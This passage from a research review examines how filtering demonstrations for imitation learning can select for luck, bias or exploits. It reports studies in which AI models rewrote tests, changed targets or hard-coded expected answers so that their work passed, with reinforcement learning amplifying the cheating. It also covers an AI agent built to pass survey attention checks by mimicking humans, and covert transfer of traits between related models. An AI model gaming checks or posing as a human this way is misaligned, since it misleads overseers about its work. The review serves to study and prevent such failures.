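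The claim about LoRA has not held up well. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA add-on. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But full training passed on the preference when they supplied far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full training, in a different family of models.

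A firmer limit is that the teacher and student should be closely related. Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared starting weights. In their account, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. To measure what happens as the relationship weakens, Tang and colleagues counted the students whose preference for the target animal was higher than in any comparable student trained on neutral numbers.

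| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results involve the Pythia family of small models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger chat models, Qwen and OLMo. When the OLMo teacher preferred cats, the Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

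A human demonstrator shares no weights with the system being trained, so these experiments give little reason to think that a person's hidden traits survive a careful review of each step. They do give a reason to exclude a distrusted AI author that is closely related to that system, even if its individual outputs pass every check. If a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority are tainted, a milder option is to use consensus across the datasets. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that does this to stop a trait from showing in a model's answers, although a model trained on a tainted dataset still learns the trait.

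### Who else disappears

Methods that delete unusual sources work best when honest people work in similar ways, and they make the remaining data more uniform. They may also delete the data of an honest minority with its own way of working, because it looks much like data from a group of saboteurs.

Filters for training text are an early example of how a quality standard can favour certain people. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of classifier that OpenAI had used to select web text for GPT-3, a language model, and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correlate with factual reliability. Although the classifier scored only the texts, its errors followed the students' backgrounds,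 so it was partly selecting people.

Lucy and colleagues later looked at writers more directly in *AboutMe* (2024). They collected 10.3 million website owners' descriptions of themselves and ran ten common filters on their pages. Some quality filters behaved more like topic filters. Filters meant to keep English text missed some English pages from certain parts of the world.

Developers also screen people before they start work. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. Candidates took a test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. The researchers used about 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

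A screening test that compares candidates' answers with the researchers' own catches careless people, but it can also exclude people who disagree. Suppose the test has 20 questions, and the same fifth of the public sincerely disagrees with the researchers on six of them. Someone in that fifth who agrees with the researchers on the other 14 scores 70%, and fails if the pass mark is higher. The minority then goes from a fifth of the candidates to none of the labellers, even though its members made no mistakes.

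The harm to InstructGPT itself was hard to see. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, a second group of labellers, who had neither taken the test nor produced training data, preferred the model's answers about as often as the first group did. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and an average preference may not reflect what a small minority thinks.

Excluding weaker workers also removes examples of some situations. An experienced agent rarely locks an account by accident, so a system trained only on her recordings will have few examples of how to recover from that mistake. According to Sojib and Begum, inefficient recordings in the earlier RoboMimic robot data made one policy more robust because they covered more situations.

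A developer can reduce these losses by comparing people within groups, keeping the better half of the agents for each language, region or type of request instead of the better half overall. Another option is to keep everyone and trust each person only where they are competent. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) does this without scores or rankings. The method requires only a label showing who produced each recording.

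Their method, ILEED, gives each demonstrator a list of skill levels and each situation a list of the skills it requires. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a number, which the method converts into an expertise ρ between 0 and 1. It then assumes that the person chooses among |A| possible actions with probability

ρπ*(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|,

where π* is the ideal policy. An expert follows π* and a complete novice acts at random. With four possible replies, one of them ideal, someone with an expertise of 0.6 picks the ideal reply 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Training searches for the policy and the levels of expertise that together make the recorded actions most probable. If it sets every level to 1, the result is ordinary behavioural cloning.

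On data from simple grid worlds, robot tasks and chess endgames, ILEED did better than the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. But it treats poor work as random noise. A shortcut that most agents take in the same way isn't random, so ILEED could learn it as the ideal policy and give low skill ratings to the few agents who avoid it. The method may suit a desk where agents make random mistakes better than one where many of them game the score.

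### Good records that come from cheating

A filter on people rewards whoever has the best record, and people can improve their records without doing better work. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) measured how common this was among teachers in Chicago's public schools, where test scores had begun to carry serious consequences. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

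They looked for two signs. The first was a large gain in scores that vanished the next year, when the pupils had different teachers. They ranked every class's gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 scores 1.81. One that ranks 0.95 and then 0.5, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, scores 1.15. The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

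Strange answers and large, short-lived score gains can each occur by chance. The two were only weakly related in most classes, but among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with such gains rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating by teachers or administrators. They estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1–2.1% of classes on any one test, and in about 4–5% of classes a year on at least one of four tests.

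The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed many cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. It found only 4% of cases in which a quarter of the class had three consecutive answers corrected, and fewer than 60% when half the class had six corrected. Incentives also affected cheating, which rose sharply in low-achieving classes, but not in others, after the school system raised the stakes in 1996.

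A 5% rate of cheating may be tolerable if nobody selects on the score, but keeping only the top tenth of teachers by their pupils' gains could raise the cheats' share to half, by the limit from the previous section.

In 2002 the school system let the economists Jacob and Levitt test their method in advance (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). They helped choose 117 classes for a retest a few weeks after the original exam, in which specially trained staff gave a different version of the test. Of these classes, 76 were suspected of cheating. The other 41 had either made large gains with normal-looking answers or been chosen at random.

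In reading, a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The most suspicious classes had gained nearly twice the average, but they lost 16.2 points on the retest, and without those false gains they were average. Classes with large gains and normal answers had gained 20.6 points and kept all of it. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points. A filter on the original scores would therefore have ranked teachers who had likely cheated above the good teachers.

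Suspicion alone is still a poor reason to exclude someone. In mathematics, the most suspicious classes kept above-average gains even after the retest. Jacob and Levitt think this is because they had picked those classes partly for their large gains, so the false alarms were mainly teachers whose pupils had really improved. The school system investigated 29 classrooms, far fewer than had been under suspicion. A developer can likewise use statistics to decide whom to audit, and exclude only those whose misconduct the audit confirms. This also preserves more diversity than ranking people does, because demonstrations from slow or unusual workers stay in the data.

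People can improve their recorded results, without falsifying them, by choosing easier work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on deaths after heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove and colleagues (2003) used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery, relative to those in other states, as measured by hospital spending on them in the previous year. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The data don't show individual surgeons turning sicker patients away, but the shift in who received surgery is what we would expect if they did.

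The report cards already adjusted for patients' risk, but that wasn't enough, presumably because doctors who examine a patient know things that the adjustment leaves out. Support agents who can read a ticket before accepting it are in a similar position. Adjusting for difficulty works well when workloads differ by accident, but when people can choose their tasks, a developer needs to judge them on work they didn't choose.

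### Workers who aren't people

All of these methods assume that a name in the database belongs to a human who did the work, and with paid online workers this is often untrue. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that about 30% of online workers asked to summarise texts used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The summaries written with a language model were of high quality but resembled one another. Summaries from workers asked not to use one contained less of the essential information.

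This is a problem for any filter that ranks people by quality, since it may keep the workers who had a machine do the task. Simple attention checks don't help. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including typos.

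Suppose 20% of the accounts on a platform are agents like this one, and a developer keeps only the accounts that pass five out of five checks. If honest humans pass each check 90% of the time, 59% of them pass all five, compared with 99% of the agents. The agents' share of the remaining accounts rises from 20% to 30%. Selecting further for quality or speed could raise it much more.

The statistical defences can fail here as well. AI accounts can produce long and consistent records, so their reliability will be high. If many of them run on the same model, they will also agree with one another more closely than people do, and a method that removes sources far from the median may delete humans. Once AI accounts make up more than half of the total, the method will treat them as the honest majority.

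The developer also loses the track record that made human behaviour worth imitating. If a model related to the one in training runs the accounts, the model in training could pick up the other model's traits through subliminal learning, even from work that passes every review.

Higher quality standards make this worse, so developers have to check where the work came from. Known employees recorded at their own desks are a safer source than anonymous accounts, but only if the company also records when they use an AI assistant. For online workers, a developer can verify identities, supervise some sessions live, and compare each person's supervised and unsupervised work. Someone who writes much better summaries when unsupervised is a good candidate for an audit.

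## What happens when only successful episodes are kept?

With an outcome filter, the developer runs behavioural cloning only on the episodes that met the target, regardless of who performed them. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), describes a version that ranks demonstrations by total score and keeps the top k%. It classes this as a simple form of reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The label may seem odd, because the training step only copies recorded actions and doesn't use the scores.

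### How the score gets into the policy

The score enters through the choice of data. Suppose people reach situation s in N episodes. They take action a in N × π(a|s) of them, and a fraction Q(s,a) of those go on to succeed. The number of successes after action a is therefore N × π(a|s) × Q(s,a). The number of successes after any action is N × V(s), where V(s) is the average chance of success in that situation. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of action a in the kept data, which is also what a well-fitted clone learns:

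π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s,a)/V(s).

An action with twice the average chance of success becomes twice as common in the kept data, and an action that never succeeds disappears. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule for policies that learn to produce a requested outcome.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing failed episodes as a kind of reward-weighted training, in which each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. Russo shows that when training starts from a copy of the human policy, the first small step on the successes moves the policy in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. If the developer collected fresh episodes after every step, the two methods would differ only in step size. Imitating successes therefore optimises the policy for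 whatever the filter counts as success, even if that is a flawed proxy.

One round of filtering may barely improve the success rate. In an example from Russo, people choose equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After filtering, the clone picks the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better action would raise it to 50.5%, a gain 100 times as large.

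To a first approximation, the relative gain equals the χ² divergence between the clone and the original policy, summed over the steps of a successful episode and averaged across such episodes. Developers can therefore estimate the gain with little effort before deployment by training one policy on all the episodes and another on the successes, then measuring the divergence between them. If "success" is a proxy, though, this estimates the gain on the proxy.

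### A risk that disappears from the data

Suppose support agents repair corrupted mailboxes. On 80% of tickets they run a standard repair, which solves the problem 40% of the time and never does any damage. On the other 20% they rebuild the mailbox, which solves the problem 60% of the time but destroys the customer's messages 10% of the time. The developer keeps only solved tickets and counts any ticket with lost messages as a failure. For 1,000 tickets, the records look like this:

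| | Standard repair | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 800 | 200 |
| Solved | 320 | 120 |
| Unsolved, no damage | 480 | 60 |
| Messages lost | 0 | 20 |

The filter keeps 440 tickets, and 120 of them (27.3%) are rebuilds in which no messages were lost. But the clone will rebuild mailboxes on 27.3% of its tickets, and one rebuild in ten will still destroy messages, so the rate of damage rises from 2.0% to 2.7%.

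Counting damage as a failure removed the damage from the data, but it treated losing a customer's messages as no worse than leaving a ticket unsolved. Suppose that losing a customer's messages does ten times as much harm as solving a ticket does good. Then, per 100 tickets, the agents' work was worth 44 − 20 = 24 solved tickets. The clone solves more tickets than the agents did, but its work is worth less, at 45.5 − 27.3, or about 18.

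Repeating the process makes this worse. If the developer trains on the clone's own successes, each round multiplies the odds of a rebuild by 60/40, or 1.5. After five rounds the policy rebuilds 65% of mailboxes and destroys messages on 6.5% of tickets, even though none of the training sets contains a lost message.

A developer can fix this by scoring outcomes in proportion to their value and keeping each episode with a probability equal to its score. Russo shows that this preserves the guarantee of improvement on the original objective. In the mailbox example, a solved ticket scores 1, a ticket with lost messages scores 0, and an unsolved ticket scores 10/11 because it is far closer in value to a solved ticket than to one with lost messages. The filter then keeps 91% of the unsolved tickets. The share of rebuilds falls to 18.7%, and the value of the work rises from 24 to 25, a small improvement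 that depends on keeping most of the failures.

### Luck and high thresholds

The mailbox problem is an example of what Paster and colleagues call counting on luck. Rebuilding never destroys messages in the kept data, so those data misrepresent how mailboxes respond to it. Besides their gambling example, Paster and colleagues ran tests on two games in which chance matters. Their baseline policy learned to imitate what the recorded players did when they achieved a requested result. If the requested result is simply a win, this amounts to imitating the winning episodes.

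One game was a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, in which the policy won if it built a tile worth 128. The recordings covered 5 million moves by two programs, one that played randomly and one that had been trained. The baseline won 57% of its games. A policy trained on group averages, the remedy in the gambling example, won 81%. Using all of the data instead of 5% did not help the baseline.

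The other game was Connect Four, against an opponent with a 20% chance of ignoring the rightmost column. Some of the recordings came from a player who always dropped pieces in that column, which works only when the opponent fails to block it. With the losses removed, this strategy looks like good play. The averaging method again did better than the baseline.

Russo later analysed when a stricter filter helps and when it selects for luck. In one example, there are 100 actions with scores between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and rarely scores far from that. If the filter keeps episodes that score above 0.8, the steady action passes about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so the filter favours the better action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts those rates to 1.5% and 6.4%, so the filter favours the worse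 actions and the clone's average score falls below that of the original policy.

A developer who keeps only near-perfect episodes may be selecting for risky choices that happened to work. A high threshold also favors exploits, because a faked result can easily be perfect.

### Wins in games between people

Computer game recordings allow a test of this filter on human data, because every match has a clear result. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) cloned players of StarCraft II, a strategy game, from different selections of matches. The selections combined a filter on people, by skill rating, with a filter on results. The paper then measured how often each clone beat the game's "very hard" built-in opponent.

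| Matches used for training | Number of episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Rating above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Rating above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| All from the first row, then wins at a rating above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Dropping the losses of strong players cut the win rate from 65% to 51%. It also halved the amount of data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the losses were useful in themselves or the policy just needed more examples. After the policy had trained on all the data, a final stage of training on winning matches did help. But those matches also came from better players, and the final stage gave the policy extra training, so either could explain some of the improvement.

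The paper argues that winning is a weak signal when skill varies, because the winner of a match between two beginners would consistently lose to the loser of a match between two professionals. In another experiment, the researchers trained a policy with a label for whether each recorded player had won, but setting the label to "won" did not change how the policy played.

Developers still filter episodes by result, usually late in training. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on about 840,000 human matches of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. They trained first on all the matches, then only on winners of any rank, and finally only on winners from the higher ranks. The larger of their two policies won 45.4% of its test games before the training on winners and 80.9% after it.

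The result is encouraging, but no experiment tested the filter on wins separately from the second phase's other changes, a lower learning rate and more training. In the first round, about 90% of the overall improvement in predicting players' inputs came before any filtering began. Later, when the policies trained only on top-ranked winners, they kept getting better at predicting those players but got worse at predicting others.

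### An early test against maximisers

None of these games had a gap between the score and what the developers wanted. Carey deliberately created such gaps in a small, early test of whether imitating top-scoring human episodes protects against exploits. Each of the three simulated tasks had a true score and a proxy, and the policies could observe only the proxy.

| Task | Human episodes | Proxy | True goal |
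|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far it leans forward at the ankle | Stay up and travel far |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

For each task, Carey compared imitation of all the episodes, imitation of only the episodes that scored highest on the proxy, and a reinforcement learning system that maximised the proxy. The reinforcement learning systems all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely.

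The filtered imitators beat the maximisers on the true score in all three tasks. In Hopper, keeping only the top 1% worked much better than plain imitation, which keeps everything, but milder filters made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

Filtering worked best in Hopper, contrary to what the theory would have predicted. The quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits, and only Video Pinball had one, because the hidden part of its score was a penalty and could never be positive. In Hopper, forward lean went along with good performance among the human players, even though maximising it was disastrous. Unlike a maximiser, which needs the proxy to hold everywhere, a filter needs it to be informative only within the range of what people do.

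The poor results elsewhere may come from a lack of data. The top eighth of 380 pinball episodes is fewer than 50 games, and stricter filters didn't clearly raise even the proxy score in that task. The experimenter and a student volunteer supplied the Mountain Car and Hopper episodes, and they presumably had little reason to cheat, so the experiment is better evidence about the exploits a maximiser invents than about exploits already present in human demonstrations.

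### Exploits that pass the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits that were already in the demonstrations. AI models, not people, produced those demonstrations, so the rates of cheating may not carry over to human work. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The solver receives two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test that checks the answer, and can edit both. Instead of writing a correct formula, the solver can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number that is easy to reach.

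The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits. The filter hardly raised their share because it kept nearly every solution. It also couldn't remove any exploits, because a solution counts as an exploit only if it passes the test.

On hard puzzles, the cheating rate may also be much higher than the 1.2% average, because o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution. Suppose that, in 100 attempts at a hard puzzle, a model solves it 5 times, gives up honestly 85 times and cheats 10 times. The filter keeps only the 5 solutions and the 10 cheating attempts, so two-thirds of the kept attempts are cheating.

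The researchers then trained other models in two stages. The models first imitated the kept solutions, then practised on new puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test. After imitation alone, the rate of exploits was close to zero, as expected, since almost 99% of the solutions they had imitated were honest. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

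Neither of these two models had learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating o4-mini. Of the eight models the researchers trained this way, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat.

The formula for outcome filters suggests why such a small share matters. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time and exploits always pass. Each round of selection then doubles the odds of an exploit. Exploits that start at 1.2% become the majority after 7 rounds, and those that start at one in a million do so after 20. Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, although it doesn't work in separate rounds.

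Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated on less than 20% of puzzles. To test whether the smaller models' training data had just contained too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of exactly 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each on these sets. In all three, cheating started earlier when the training set contained more exploits.

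| Model | Cheating rate with 5% exploits | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

The researchers conclude that the proportion of exploits drives the effect. The test alone doesn't establish this, because the number of exploits in a fixed-size set rises with their proportion. Comparing it with the main experiment gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on less than 20% of puzzles after training on 15,599 solutions that included nearly 190 exploits, but on about 80% after training on 2,000 solutions that included only 100. If the proportion drives the effect, discarding honest failures is harmful even though it adds no exploits, because exploits then make up a larger share of the data.

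The training data may also teach a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The models also differ in size, so imitation may not be the only cause of this difference.

Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions were exploits before this training, and 38% were afterwards. Here the models typically hard-coded the answers that the visible tests expected instead of rewriting the test. An AI monitor identified the exploits, and its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

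The best remedy was a better outcome filter. When the researchers removed every exploit before the imitation stage and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. This filter required an exact check of whether each formula was correct, which is easy in arithmetic but rarely available for human work. Even an exact check would keep a correct answer whose author had first reasoned about how to cheat.

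### What the failed episodes contained

Outcome filters also discard good work that happened to end badly. Suppose agents make a serious mistake on 200 of 1,000 tickets. They respond well to half of these mistakes, and 30% of those tickets still succeed. They respond badly to the other half, and only 10% of those tickets succeed. Tickets without a mistake succeed 90% of the time.

The filter keeps 720 tickets without a mistake, 30 with a good recovery and 10 with a bad one. Good recoveries outnumber bad ones by three to one, which matches the formula. But the filter also reduces the examples of what to do after a mistake from 200 to 40. It discards 70 of the 100 good recoveries, which the policy will need if it makes new mistakes of its own.

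Hard tasks become rare in the same way. If half of all tickets are easy and are resolved 90% of the time, and half are hard and are resolved 10% of the time, then 90% of the kept tickets are easy. With unlimited data this imbalance wouldn't matter, because the formula applies to each situation separately. With a few thousand tickets, the policy may learn little about the hard ones.

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work at a computer's command line, finds that recoverable failures are under-represented in training data. Failed installations and abandoned repairs are more direct examples of how to diagnose a problem than the commands that finally worked. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore uses more than the final result to decide whether an episode is worth learning from. Under its criteria, ruling out an unworkable approach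 counts as progress, and an episode with errors is acceptable if the system notices them, corrects them and carries on. The criteria also take into account that a successful episode may rely on a leaked answer.

Another way to use failed episodes is to relabel each one with the outcome it did reach. If a customer wanted a refund and got a replacement, the ticket becomes an example of how to arrange a replacement. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this can backfire, because it pools actions that people took for different purposes.

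Suppose action A leads to a refund 60% of the time and to a replacement otherwise, and action B does the reverse. Half of the customers want refunds, and for them agents choose A 95% of the time. For the other half, agents choose B 95% of the time. When the tickets from both groups are pooled, A and B are equally common, and A accounts for 60% of the tickets that ended in a refund. A policy trained on the new labels will therefore choose A for only 60% of the customers who want a refund, and will succeed with 52% of them, compared with 59% for the agents. In Eysenbach and colleagues' own two-task example, the loss was about 13%. They prove that, under some assumptions, a modified version of the method always improves the policy.

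Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, looked directly for the useful parts of failed episodes. The demonstrators were again AI models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 completed only about 35% of the training tasks. A smaller model was trained on those successful episodes and then on its own successful ones, but it still failed many of the remaining tasks. It often bought one of the first products listed even when none of them fitted the request. Many of the episodes in which GPT-4 had looked at the next page instead had failed for other reasons, so the filter had removed them.

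The researchers found such actions by restarting the task from several points along each failed episode and letting the smaller model finish it. If the model failed from one point but succeeded from a later one, GPT-4's actions in between had probably helped, so the researchers added them to the training data. If it succeeded from the earlier point but failed from the later one, the actions in between were probably harmful, so the researchers left them out and looked for a way to recover from the position those actions had led to. The resulting model completed 62% of the test tasks, compared with 53.6% for a model trained only on successful episodes and 35.6% for GPT-4.

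The method requires restarting a task from the middle, which a simulated shop allows. A support desk can't put a customer back into the same conversation, so someone would have to read the failed tickets and judge which replies were good.

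## What happens when single actions are removed?

Judging steps one by one lets a developer keep good replies from failed tickets and drop bad ones from successful tickets. But each step is part of the context for the steps after it, so what the policy learns depends on both which steps the filter rejects and what the developer does with them.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Suppose a person steers a robot arm to put a can in a bin, in an episode with six steps. She reaches for the can, misses it by closing the gripper too early, recovers by opening the gripper and backing off, grasps the can, lifts it, and drops it in the bin.

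An outcome filter keeps all six actions because the can ended up in the bin, so the policy learns to miss some of the time. A filter that rejects any episode containing a mistake discards all six, including a good example of how to recover. A developer who filters by step can reject only the miss, and can then *delete* it from the record, *mask* it so that it remains only as context, or *replace* it with a better action.

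| Treatment | What the policy learns about the first attempt | What it learns about recovering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the episode | To miss | To back off after a miss |
| Reject the episode | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delete the miss | Nothing | To back off, with no miss in the history |
| Mask the miss | Nothing | To back off after a miss |
| Replace the miss | To grasp properly | To back off after a miss, if the later steps keep their original history |

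For a policy that takes only the current situation as input, deleting an action and masking it have the same effect, because both remove one situation-action pair from the training set. They differ when the input also includes earlier steps. If an attempt to grasp a can is deleted, the arm appears to back away for no reason, and the policy may learn to back away from cans it hasn't tried to grasp.

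In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) deleted malformed commands from recordings of an AI model writing software. The model had often commented on its errors in later turns, and those comments now referred to commands that were no longer there. The researchers had a model rewrite the comments and left the remaining commands and the computer's responses unchanged. This works if the deleted command had no effect on anything else. A robot that misses a can may knock it over, and deleting that action would make the can seem to fall by itself.

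Masking leaves no such gap. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of an AI model fixing software bugs for error messages and masked the actions that had caused them. The errors stayed in the context, so the policy could still learn how to respond to them. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) does the same with failed image edits. *Agentic-R1* (2025) masks longer stretches of reasoning that come before a switch from a wrong approach to a correct one.

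Deleting or masking an action doesn't give the policy a better one to copy. If other people handled the same situation well, the policy can learn from them. If the filter rejects every recorded action in a situation, the policy has to rely on what it learned from similar situations.

Replacing an action supplies the missing example, but it can make the rest of the record inconsistent. If the arm now grasps the can at the first attempt, it has no reason to back off, as the record still shows it doing. The developer can avoid this by training on the better action at that point only and keeping the original history for the later steps. The developer can also correct an action before anything responds to it. Tao and colleagues did this with some malformed commands, for example by trimming a request for lines past the end of a file, so the session continued from a valid command.

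*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared masking and rewriting on the same recordings. The researchers had an AI model carry out tasks with a set of instructions in view, then trained it on its successful episodes with the instructions removed. The trained model often cited the removed instructions.

| Training data for the smaller model | Online shop: success | Online shop: episodes citing missing instructions | Household tasks: success | Household tasks: episodes citing missing instructions |
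|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.2% | 46.0% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| Faulty sentences masked | 41.6% | 3.4% | 85.0% | 4.4% |
| Faulty sentences rewritten | 37.4% | 13.2% | 85.4% | 1.8% |

Neither method was better in both settings. Masking worked even though it affected at most 1.2% of the smaller model's training text. When the researchers instead masked a similar amount of randomly chosen text in the shop task, 49.4% of episodes still cited missing instructions. However, these faults were sentences in the model's reasoning. A wrong action may be harder to correct because it changes what happens next.

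### When mistakes are worth keeping

A developer could also remove both the miss and the recovery, leaving a clean record of a successful grasp. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the equivalent in mathematics in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained language models from scratch on computer-generated problems. Some training sets had flawless solutions, while others of the same total length had solutions with wrong steps, each followed immediately by a marker for going back and then a correct step.

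On one set of hard problems, models trained on flawless solutions reached 78% accuracy, and models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of an error before each step reached 94%. Masking the errors during training made little difference (93%). The models learned to correct their mistakes without making many more of them.

One reason may be that the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half of the recorded attempts are wrong. Each correct option appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most common option will be right. Human mistakes are often less varied. If half of all agents make the same mistake and the rest split between two correct replies, the mistake is the most common option, and masking it matters much more.

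Results are similar with more realistic errors. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) used wrong answers that AI models had given, followed by a critique and a correction. They masked the wrong answer and trained on the rest. Without the mask, scores fell on every benchmark.

The ability to recover from mistakes can also be hard to add later. Ye, Xu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a model trained on flawless solutions, using solutions that included corrections, and its accuracy didn't improve significantly. Retraining all of its weights worked, but took about as much training as including the corrections from the start.

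### Scoring steps by progress

Reviewing every step by hand is slow, and a failed grasp produces no error message. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores robot recordings automatically by checking whether the task is progressing.

They first train a model to look at two frames from a recording and estimate how much time separates them. It chooses among five ranges, from under half a second to over five seconds. If most of the recordings show competent work, this estimate measures how long the change between the frames normally takes. The method then takes two-second windows and calculates

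window score = 2 − estimated progress in seconds.

If two seconds of work achieve what normally takes half a second, the window scores 1.5. The higher the score, the worse the work.

The method divides each window's score evenly among its steps, then sums each step's shares from all the windows that contain it. A discount factor carries part of each step's total over to the next step. Finally, the method averages each step's total with the mean for the whole episode and drops any step whose averaged score is above a threshold.

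Suppose each step in the can episode takes one second, so a window covers two steps. The reach and the miss together make one second of progress, the miss and the recovery make none, the recovery and the grasp make one, and the later pairs make two. The windows score 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the method carries half of each total forward, the steps score as follows.

| Step | Shares from windows | After carrying forward | Final score |
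|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Miss | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Recovery | 1.5 | 2.38 | 1.82 |
| Grasp | 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| Lift | 0 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Drop | 0 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The recovery gets the worst score, although it is one of the most useful steps to keep. The windows alone can't separate it from the miss, and the discount then adds the blame for the miss to the recovery. Zhang and colleagues describe the discount as passing blame backward, to the actions that led to a bad situation, but their printed formula passes it forward. If the formula passed blame backward, the miss would score 2.38 after this stage and the recovery 1.75.

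The episode's mean also raises the scores of good steps. The drop was flawless but scores 0.84, whereas it would score 0 in a flawless episode. SCIZOR therefore partly filters by episode. In the researchers' tests, leaving out either the mean or the discount lowered success on all four tasks.

Enough recoveries seem to have survived the filtering, whatever effect the formula has on them. In tests on real robots, the policy trained on the filtered data returned to its path after a failure and tried again, while the one trained on all the data tended to pause or oscillate. The filter may have helped by removing pauses that followed failures in the recordings.

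A rejected step can also remain in the training data, because some of the policies predict ten actions at once and each sample that passes the filter keeps its full sequence of actions. An earlier sample can therefore still train the policy to produce the rejected action.

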